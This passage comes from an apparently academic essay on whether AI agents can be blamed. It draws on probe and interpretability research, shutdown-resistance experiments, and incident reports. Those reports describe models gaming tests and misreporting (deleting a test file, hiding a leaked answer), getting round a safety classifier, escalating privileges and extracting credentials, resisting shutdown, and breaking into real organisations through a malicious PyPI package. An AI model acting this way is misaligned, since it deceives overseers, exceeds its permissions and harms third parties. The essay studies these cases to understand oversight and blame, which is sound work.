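One way to test a deception probe is to change the writing style of its input. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with models of four sizes. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style changed. After training on a variety of styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data. This problem seems fixable if someone anticipates it.

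Some kinds of lie are harder to catch. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- facts about the world
- logical inferences
- facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- descriptions of conduct that people generally recognise as right or wrong

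Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and did well on the other four kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. They conclude that models have some general signals of truth and others that are specific to one subject, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. They warn that new kinds of deception may still escape a detector trained on very varied data.

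Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also change how well a probe works. Probes trained on the statements about definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe tested on last year's version of the firm's agent may therefore not work on this year's.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that researchers should look for a universal deception detector. Their best single probe improved detection by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception to look for and using a probe that matches it. This is reasonable for a company monitoring its own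 systems, but an investigator who doesn't yet know what the agent was doing may not know which probe to use.

Even an excellent detector would produce many false accusations if it were the only evidence. Suppose a probe catches 95% of knowing deletions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If agents make 100,000 deletions and 100 of them are knowing, the probe will flag 95 knowing deletions and 999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged deletions will be knowing. In a single investigation, a flagged deletion may be much more likely to be knowing because the firm already has other grounds for suspicion, though those grounds will mostly come from the agent's behaviour.

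### Where the right answers come from

All these scores depend on someone having already decided which statements were lies. Smith and colleagues think this is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which are needed to test a detector.

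One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to hide what it was doing, or may simply have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

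It can also be unclear whether a model is deceiving someone or playing along. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie if it knew the right one, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool him would presumably not have explained this, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have wanted to deceive him and been bad at it.

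Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes, as may have happened when Gemini was told that it was Qwen. This casts some doubt on the sycophancy results. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after the user had claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and given a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a person who changed her answer after hearing from an expert might have been persuaded. If the model was persuaded too, its answer was mislabelled as a lie, and the probes that found no lie were right.

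Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these difficulties. Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. Examples would be easier to produce, but researchers would still have to establish what the model knows. They could also rely on the model's chain of thought, since a model that writes "I will mislead the user" has shown that it intends to deceive. But then they would label as honest any deception the model did not plan in writing, and their detector might learn to recognise only written plans.

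Researchers can also give a model a belief by training it on invented documents that all assume some false claim. This sometimes fails, especially if the claim is implausible, and researchers have to check whether it worked using the same methods as for any other belief. They could instead study agents doing real tasks, whose actions may contradict what they say, but realistic settings also have a larger number of innocent explanations to rule out. Or they could train detectors on simple lies and hope that they work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think this might succeed, but nobody could show that it had without the missing examples.

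Smith and colleagues use Dennett's test of successful prediction to decide what a model believes. A detector's score therefore measures how often it agrees with researchers' interpretations of the model's behaviour. The same would be true of tools that translated activations into plain English, or of models trained to report their own states, because researchers would have to check their reports against cases where they already knew what the model believed.

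This makes internal evidence depend on behavioural evidence, but it can still be useful. People first judged thermometers partly by whether they rose in things that felt hot, and later learned to trust a thermometer over what a cold hand feels. Similarly, if a probe's results matched behaviour in hundreds of clear cases, people could use it to correct a hasty judgment in an unclear one. It would be much harder to use probes to show that interpreting behaviour is unreliable in general, since that would also discredit the labels used to test the probes.

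Checking interpretability tools against behaviour doesn't show that interpretivism is true either. People once had little besides their feelings of hot and cold to check thermometers against, but temperature isn't a feeling. A representationalist can likewise say that beliefs aren't behaviour, even if we have little else to check our tools against.

The firm can be confident about what the agent believed only in runs where the agent's behaviour leaves little doubt, for instance because the agent warned the manager that a folder was live and then left it alone. But the firm wants to use the probe on a run where the behaviour does leave doubt. The agent may have been working differently in that run, which may be why its behaviour was unclear.

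A model may also deceive without having any internal representation of deception for a detector to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A program that searches through possible moves may play discovered attacks often enough for an opponent to plan around them, although nothing inside the program stands for "discovered attack". If a model's deceptions arose this way, a deception probe could fail even though the behavioural pattern was real.

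### What steering adds

Steering, which means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction, can test whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-8B along various directions that distinguish truth from falsehood, using 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio between the probability the model assigned to the right answer and the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, but the general direction, which distinguished truth from falsehood in every subject, lowered it by about 7%.

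These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence without changing its answer. But they raise the possibility that the model doesn't use the general direction to decide what to say, even though that direction was good at predicting whether a statement was true. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of the specific directions, which are the ones that actually influence the model's output. Another possible explanation is that the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which wasn't relevant to the factual questions.

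If steering the office agent from "live" to "test copy" made it more willing to delete the folder, the researchers would still need to check that they hadn't made the agent more reckless in general. They could do this by making random changes of the same size, and by testing whether the agent also became more willing to delete folders unrelated to the client.

Steering can also mislead by creating the state it is supposed to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about interventions that may activate "dormant pathways", connections the model doesn't normally use. Such an experiment shows what a state could do if someone forced the network into it. To learn what the state did on the afternoon of the deletion, researchers would have to replay that run and change the state there, which is possible only if the firm kept all of the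 model's input.

### When many explanations fit one network

The researchers might go further and try to describe the whole procedure the agent used to choose the folder. Even if they found an explanation that fit its activations perfectly and was consistent with the results of every intervention, a different explanation might fit equally well.

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

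They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the job alone, and found 85 that worked perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two possible procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

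The circuit method found far more explanations in larger networks. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the layers rose from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they learn an enormous number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to vanish in large models should explain why.

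Many of these explanations differ only about where in the network a step takes place, which doesn't affect who is to blame. The difference would matter if one explanation of the deletion included a step that checked whether the folder was live and another, equally good explanation didn't. On a representationalist view, the agent might have known the folder was live only under the first explanation.

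To claim that a network follows a certain procedure, researchers need a map that translates its activations into the steps of that procedure. They test the map by transplanting activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if researchers may use any map, however complicated, they can match any procedure for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the network never loses information about its input and has enough neurons to fit the steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable.

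Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used a task in which a language model has to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With complicated maps, they matched a procedure for this task perfectly to models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, so the match must have come from the maps.

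The usual answer is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers use linear ones, which roughly means that the maps may rotate the space of activations but not bend it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, they got a nearly perfect match only in the fully trained model, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that a rotation was also enough to find a sensible procedure in a network that compared pairs of shapes. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly. The same paper says that other researchers had found a counterexample in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but that nobody had yet found one in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

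Researchers can also apply the same method to a network with random weights, and distrust the method if it finds the same beliefs there. They can require evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out make no difference. Testing a map on new examples is necessary but not always enough, because the maps for the random models passed tests on new sentences of the same type. Preferring the simplest explanation is a weak safeguard by itself. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra part is reason enough to reject a rival.

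They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary, since several might be equally good for predicting and controlling a system. To assign blame, the firm only needs the explanations it hasn't ruled out to agree on the points that matter for blame. If all of them include the agent checking whether the folder was live and using the result, the firm doesn't need to know which is right about the rest.

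A network's mistakes also make it harder to identify what it represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that correctly judges whether two things are the same, except for one pair that it always gets wrong. Saying that the network checks for "the same, or this particular pair" and never makes a mistake fits its behaviour better than the more natural description, which is that it checks for sameness and misrepresents that pair.

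The office agent might have an internal state that normally occurs when it sees a test copy, but that also occurred when it saw the live records because the names were alike. If the state means "this is a test copy", the agent mistook the live records for a test copy. If it means "this is a test copy or has a name like one", the agent was right about the folder and had no false belief to excuse the deletion. The first description seems better because it is simpler, and because the agent would presumably treat the deletion as an error if someone pointed it out. Both reasons require a judgment about which description best explains the agent, and the second appeals to what the agent would do. The firm therefore still needs the kind of interpretation that Dennett described, even after examining the agent's internal states.

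### Why intentions are harder to find

Chalmers expects goals to be harder to detect than beliefs, because researchers can check the facts a model's beliefs are about, such as whether a folder is live, but can't check what the model wants. Smith and colleagues add that an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually work out the third. For example, a hungry dog that ignores a bowl of food probably hasn't noticed it. This inference works because animals' basic drives are fairly well known, whereas with a language model, people are often sure only of what it did.

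Beliefs and intentions are harder to identify in a chatbot, because its only actions are the things it says. When a person claims to be broke and then buys a yacht, the purchase is evidence that he doesn't believe his claim, but a chatbot that contradicts itself has only made two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues therefore expect agents to be easier to interpret, since an agent's actions can conflict with its words.

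Probes for deceptive intent exist, and Natarajan and colleagues argue that the instructions used to train them capture intent and not just the content of particular lies. But if researchers produce the training examples by telling a model to deceive someone, the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the intent. Nobody told the office agent to harm the client, so such a probe might detect nothing even if the agent had formed that aim by itself.

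An intention can also extend over many steps. The agent might decide early on to delete whatever is largest, spend an hour listing folders, and issue the command when the decision is no longer easy to find in its activations. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models still needed to write out their reasoning for complicated deceptions, so the chain of thought was often the best place to look for a plan. They expect the chain of thought to become less reliable if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

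For now, the firm can probably best infer the agent's intention by first examining its beliefs. If a probe and a steering test both indicated that the agent had registered the records as live and could use that fact, an innocent mix-up would become unlikely. To find out whether losing the records was part of the agent's aim, the firm could then return to the behavioural test and offer the agent an equally easy way to free up space.

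## What an internal finding would add or overturn on each view

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's behavioural evidence suggests that the agent knew the records were live, and researchers now examine its activations. If their methods work, they could report any of four findings:

- **Match:** a state meaning "these records are live" was active just before the delete command.
- **Absence:** they looked for such a state and didn't find one.
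- **Contradiction:** a state meaning "this is the test copy" was active.
- **Idle match:** a state meaning "these records are live" was active, but changing it makes no difference to the command.

The table gives the conclusions that people with four different views should draw. Legal functionalists, like Gervais and Nay, treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Sceptics about AI blame, like Véliz, think an AI couldn't be to blame even if it had beliefs and intentions.

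| Finding | Interpretivist | Representationalist | Legal functionalist | Sceptic about AI blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | More confident that the agent knew, especially if there were few reruns | Much more confident that it knew | Same liability, unless a human saw the finding in time to act | Agent not to blame |
| Absence | Still thinks it knew, if its behaviour is clear | Less confident, depending on how good the search was | Same liability | Agent not to blame |
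| Contradiction | Runs new tests and goes by the results | Thinks it made a mistake, if the state was in use | Same liability, but asks who let the agent confuse the folders | Agent not to blame |
| Idle match | Still thinks it knew, if the state affects its other behaviour | Still thinks it knew, but not that it acted because of what it knew | Same liability | Agent not to blame |

Smith and colleagues suggest that for representationalists, and perhaps for Dennett, explicitly representing something is enough for believing it. Both views require more than that, because an agent can represent something without believing it, as when it is only supposing it or reading about it.

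### Cheating in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a strong example of a match. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted this figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious, reasoning that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

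Anthropic's researchers examined the episode with two tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Researchers work out what a feature represents partly by looking at the texts that activate it most. The other was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe in English the content of the activations at a single point in the text.

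Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval. The verbalizer's descriptions included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

In a second episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a technically plausible reason. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer described them as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

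The internal findings add little to the evidence of concealment in the first episode, because the model had written down what it was doing. They add more in the second, where the comment gave an innocent explanation, although the model had described its own approach as "sneaky" there too.

Both episodes come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can make up details, though it regards repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the model represents it. A manipulation feature can also activate because a model is reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. When Anthropic used features to monitor training, it removed such cases before reviewing the rest. So the feature alone doesn't show that the model was manipulating anyone. Anthropic also describes no steering test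 of the features in these two episodes.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that similar behaviour is common. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It rated incidents by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, and by what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This supports the view that the model in Anthropic's episodes hid what it had done because it was trying to finish its task.

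### When researchers find nothing

No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model found the answer by accident.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the text referred to a grader, and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer, and suggested that the autoencoder might have been too small to learn that feature.

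This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the inference about the search. If the autoencoder can miss awareness of a grader, it might also miss a plan to find the answer. The model was debugging an unrelated problem, which is better evidence of an accident.

A failed search for an internal state should worry a representationalist more if the method was likely to find the state had it existed. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the office agent had a state meaning "these records are live", and the researchers' method has no false positives. If the method would find such a state 90% of the time, a failed search should lower her estimate to about 9%. If it would find the state only 30% of the time, a failed search should lower it only to about 41%.

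An interpretivist has less reason to change her mind. If the agent correctly told the manager which folders were live, and treated them differently from test copies in other tasks, she can keep saying that it knew. She might reconsider if the search showed that the agent was something like Block's lookup table.

### When an internal finding contradicts behaviour

In another case from the system card, a safety classifier (a program that checks what the model is about to do) stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan.

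The features may suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong, but the verbalizer's description was that "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. If so, the model knew what it was doing but not its moral significance, and the knowledge condition on blame may require both. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

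Internal evidence can also contradict a model's written reasoning about whether its situation is real. In one test, Mythos Preview acted as an assistant at a fictional credit union, and a customer asked to add a beneficiary to his accounts. The model inferred from small hints that he might be suicidal and gently suggested a crisis line. Its written reasoning treated him as a person in distress and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer described the exchange as "an AI safety test scenario".

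If this description was accurate, the model's behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real customer. The bookkeeping firm's reruns have the same problem, because the agent might recognise them as tests and take more care with live folders than it did on the afternoon of the deletion.

Anthropic removed the test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, and found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of the remaining turns, mostly without saying so. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company, the rate was roughly 0.3%. When researchers suppressed three directions related to evaluation in an earlier version of the model, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly in helping users with harmful requests. So recognising a test probably has some effect on what the model does.

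An interpretivist may therefore let an internal finding override the observed record if the record is a small or unrepresentative sample of what the agent would do, and the internal state has already predicted the agent's behaviour well in other cases. Suppose the office agent left the live folder alone in all fifty reruns, but a state meaning "this is a test" was active in nearly all of them. Researchers then suppress that state, and the agent deletes the folder in twenty of the next fifty reruns. If random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, the interpretivist should stop saying that the agent takes care with live records.

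If the firm can't run more tests, it may be enough that the state has predicted behaviour successfully in the past. But no internal finding could override the complete pattern of what the agent would do, because on this view the agent's beliefs consist in that pattern.

The two views therefore differ less on the "contradiction" row than they seem to. Suppose the agent treats the folder as live in every test, including those it takes to be real, while the state that researchers call "this is the test copy" is active. The most likely explanation is that the researchers have misnamed the state, since they learned what it meant from the agent's behaviour in other runs. A representationalist should usually agree. The two views differ only if there is strong independent evidence of what the state means and of its role in the agent's decisions.

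### When a matching state doesn't drive the act

Researchers can test whether an internal state drove an act by trying to change that state, but the results can be hard to interpret. In one coding session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit a digitally signed change, and the model reported that it lacked the credentials. When the user replied, "But you did it before!", the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points.

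When the researchers moderately strengthened this feature, the model searched for credentials less often because it refused to continue more often. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the model also searched less, but it never considered the risky method and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased bad behaviour and further strengthening reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the risky action and something bad about it, so a weak signal can make the model consider the action, while a strong one leads it to refuse.

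A steering test at a single strength could therefore mislead the firm. If strengthening the "live" state had no effect on the delete command, two opposite effects might have cancelled out.

Even a truly idle match doesn't show that the agent was ignorant, because an agent that knew the records were live and didn't care would delete them anyway. A representationalist can still say that the agent knew, as long as the state affects what the agent does in other situations. She should give up only the claim that the agent deleted the records *because* they were live. Under the Model Penal Code, an idle match could support a finding that the agent acted knowingly, but not that it acted purposely.

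The credentials episode fits a lower grade. Anthropic says that neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, though both indicated some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary. If a person had gone ahead in that state of mind, we would probably call it reckless.

Researchers may also find that something other than a belief or an intention drove an act. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model on transcripts cut off just before it did something destructive without permission. Steering it towards patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely and deliberation less likely. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A relaxed driver may take a bend too fast, but his mood isn't his reason for doing so. If something similar explained the deletion, the firm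 would know a cause of the command but not what the agent believed about the folder.

### What would move a lawyer or a sceptic

The legal functionalist can ignore most findings made after the harm, because they don't change the client's loss or the firm's duty to compensate. But an earlier finding can matter. During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a worrying feature was unusually active, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. A company that learned this way that its agent conceals its actions, and released it anyway, would find it harder to deny that it knew about the risk.

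The sceptic's answers are the same in every row because none of the findings shows that an AI can feel or choose freely. In one of Anthropic's results, for example, a bug in a training exercise left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. This result shouldn't satisfy Himma, who requires an ability to feel states like shame, because a model might represent guilt without feeling any.

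Someone who doubts that moral considerations can guide an AI has more reason to reconsider. Strengthening the feature for risky code made the model refuse to go on, which is some evidence that representing an action as bad can stop the model from taking it. This result is far from showing that the model understands why the action would be wrong.

### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

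Researchers can sometimes correct a mistaken attribution by changing what they tell a model. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. One possible explanation is that the models wanted to survive, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*.

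In their version of the experiment, a model works through maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. When it asks for the third problem, it also gets a warning that the next request will shut it down. If it obeys, it can't submit its answers, which it must do to finish the task.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made the next request in 7% of 1,000 runs. The other 93% include every run in which it did anything else first, such as trying to submit its answers early, so they were not necessarily all sabotage. When instructed in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of runs. When told explicitly that this took precedence over everything else and that it should keep making requests, it complied in 100%.

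Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. If it had been trying to survive, this should have made it resist more, but it still complied every time. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions about which of two goals mattered more.

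The hypothesis came partly from Gemini's chain of thought, which some people count as internal evidence. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its chain of thought mentioned needing to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini's position to being in an escape room when a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. But the hypothesis was tested behaviourally, by giving clearer instructions, which might have made no difference.

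Palisade's results were less clear-cut. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't end it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own experiment, it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. Resistance depended on how clear the instruction was, and models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This paper also describes the models as acting to complete their task.

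A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study objected that unclear instructions weren't the best explanation, since a model might see that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal but care more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a narrower explanation was enough, in which the model sees that a shutdown would stop it from doing this particular task. On either account, the model has some reason to avoid being shut down, just as a novelist who avoids danger only until her book is finished still wants to stay alive. The study counts against the idea that models value survival for its own sake, at least strongly enough to disobey a clear instruction.

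Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a weaker preference for survival. A thousand obedient runs show that resistance is rare under that wording, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one case about 95% of the time. But if instructions always outweighed Gemini's preference for survival, these runs wouldn't reveal it.

Another commenter suggested checking whether a direction in the model's activations for avoiding shutdown became more active. If this happened in every run where the model obeyed, the activity would look like a preference but have no apparent effect on behaviour. A representationalist might say that the model wanted to survive but obeyed anyway, though she would first have to show that the activity didn't just reflect the model reading about shutdown. An interpretivist would look for a situation where the preference affected what the model did, such as a free choice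 between two equally good ways to finish the task, only one of which ended in a shutdown.

A representationalist can rely on behaviour alone when the possible inner explanations predict different behaviour, someone has run the tests that separate them, and any remaining explanations are alike in the ways that matter for blame. She doesn't need a probe to reject the claim that Gemini was determined to survive regardless of its instructions, because a desire that strong would have shown up even when the instructions were clear. She also doesn't need one to conclude that the office agent can tell live records from test copies, if it does so reliably across many different tasks and labels. She needs one more when judging the deletion itself, if the agent's behaviour in that run fits both a mix-up and a knowing deletion.

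## When an AI acted on a mistake

Suppose the office agent really did mistake the client's live records for the test copy. The firm still has to decide how much that excuses, because some mistakes are much better excuses than others.

### How excuses work

J. L. Austin, in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility. If the agent had deleted the records to stop a virus from spreading to every other client, the firm might decide that the deletion was justified, but a mix-up doesn't justify it.

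Austin also distinguished mistakes from accidents. Suppose your donkey and mine share a field, and I decide to shoot mine. If I aim at your donkey because I think it is mine, I shoot it by mistake. If I aim at mine but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours, I shoot it by accident. An agent that chose the live folder, thinking it was the test copy, made a mistake. An agent that meant to delete the test copy but copied the wrong path into its command had something more like an accident, which clearer labels would do little to prevent.

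Few excuses clear a person completely, and Austin thought that how much an excuse reduces blame depends on what is at stake. "I didn't notice" may excuse treading on a snail, but not treading on a baby. It is also a much worse excuse for losing three months of invoices than for losing a temporary file.

H. L. A. Hart thought the law should accept excuses because it is unfair to punish people who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to do what the law required. A clerk whose screen shows the wrong folder names has no fair opportunity to spare the live records.

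Courts excuse mistakes of fact more readily than mistakes of law. A clerk who shreds tax records because he thinks they are blank forms has made a mistake of fact, and he lacks the knowledge that a serious offence would usually require. If he knows what they are but wrongly thinks the law lets him shred them after a year, he has made a mistake of law, which usually doesn't excuse him, because excusing it would give people a reason not to find out what the law says.

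Someone who acts on a mistake of fact can still be partly to blame. A man who fires a gun as a joke, sincerely believing it is empty, isn't a murderer. But he may be guilty of negligent homicide if he never checked, and if he suspected it was loaded, he was reckless.

In a 1961 essay on negligence, Hart argued that punishment is fair only if the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and could have taken them with the capacities he actually had. The second condition is hard to check in a human, but the firm can rerun its agent to the point just before the deletion and ask which folder is live. If the agent checks the dates on the invoices and answers correctly, it could have found out which folder was live.

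### False beliefs, misread instructions and confident errors

An AI can be wrong about its surroundings, for example by taking a real server for a simulated one, or about what someone asked it to do. If a manager writes "clear out the old Henderson files", meaning the duplicates, and the agent deletes everything about Henderson, the agent knows which files it is deleting but has misread the instruction. This is a better excuse the more ambiguous the instruction was, and a worse one the more easily the agent could have asked.

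Some errors come from how a model was trained, not from anything misleading in the situation. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, mentions a model trained on scans of Covid patients, some standing and some lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict serious illness from a patient's position. The model presumably had no beliefs about the patients, so calling its errors "mistakes" means only that its outputs were wrong.

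A language model's confident errors are harder to classify. When the agent writes "this is the test copy", it may believe this, or it may be producing the kind of sentence that usually comes next in such a log. In the second case, there is no false belief to excuse the error. A clerk who told his manager that a folder was safe to delete, without caring whether it was, would be closer to reckless than mistaken.

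### Anthropic's three breaches

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It found the break-ins by searching its records after OpenAI reported that OpenAI models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by a partner company called Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic concluded that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated.

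In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this. The company said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they said. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed, interrupted the models with questions, and examined their activations. They found that the models had made quite different mistakes.

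Claude Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked was real. In an exercise, the model failed to break into its intended target, a fictional company, and then found the website of a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses from the site and deleted an account. When researchers interrupted the transcript with questions, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% that it was authorised to be there. It thought the company most likely had an arrangement with the organisers.

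If the model believed this, it made a mistake of fact, like a locksmith who breaks into the wrong house because it has the right name on the gate. In one answer, though, it said that taking part in the exercise was the authorisation. That is closer to a mistake of law, because the mistake is about what counts as permission.

The model seems to have genuinely believed it had permission. It acted against the company in 69% of reruns, but this fell to about 23% when researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero with an explicit message from the operator. The belief was still careless. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had none. It could therefore have worked out that it lacked permission, which makes it negligent by Hart's test.

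**An internal research model** tried harder to find out where it was. After its intended target automatically shut down, it reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) considering whether the internet was real. Genuine security certificates and other evidence suggested that it was, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that the machines near its target belonged to other contestants' exercises. It then broke into one of those machines.

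The model's reading of the evidence was lopsided. A separate copy, shown each observation by itself, classified 66% of them as pointing to the real internet, while the original had classified only 31% that way. The original eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated its stopping as an encouraging sign, but when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

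Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Nobody had registered that package name, and the model decided to publish a malicious package under it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, but most email providers required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It finally found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real machines installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

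Mythos 5 had some reasons to think all this was simulated. The prompt said so, and such exercises often include realistic details. The model also didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates (they were genuine), and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that somebody had staged them.

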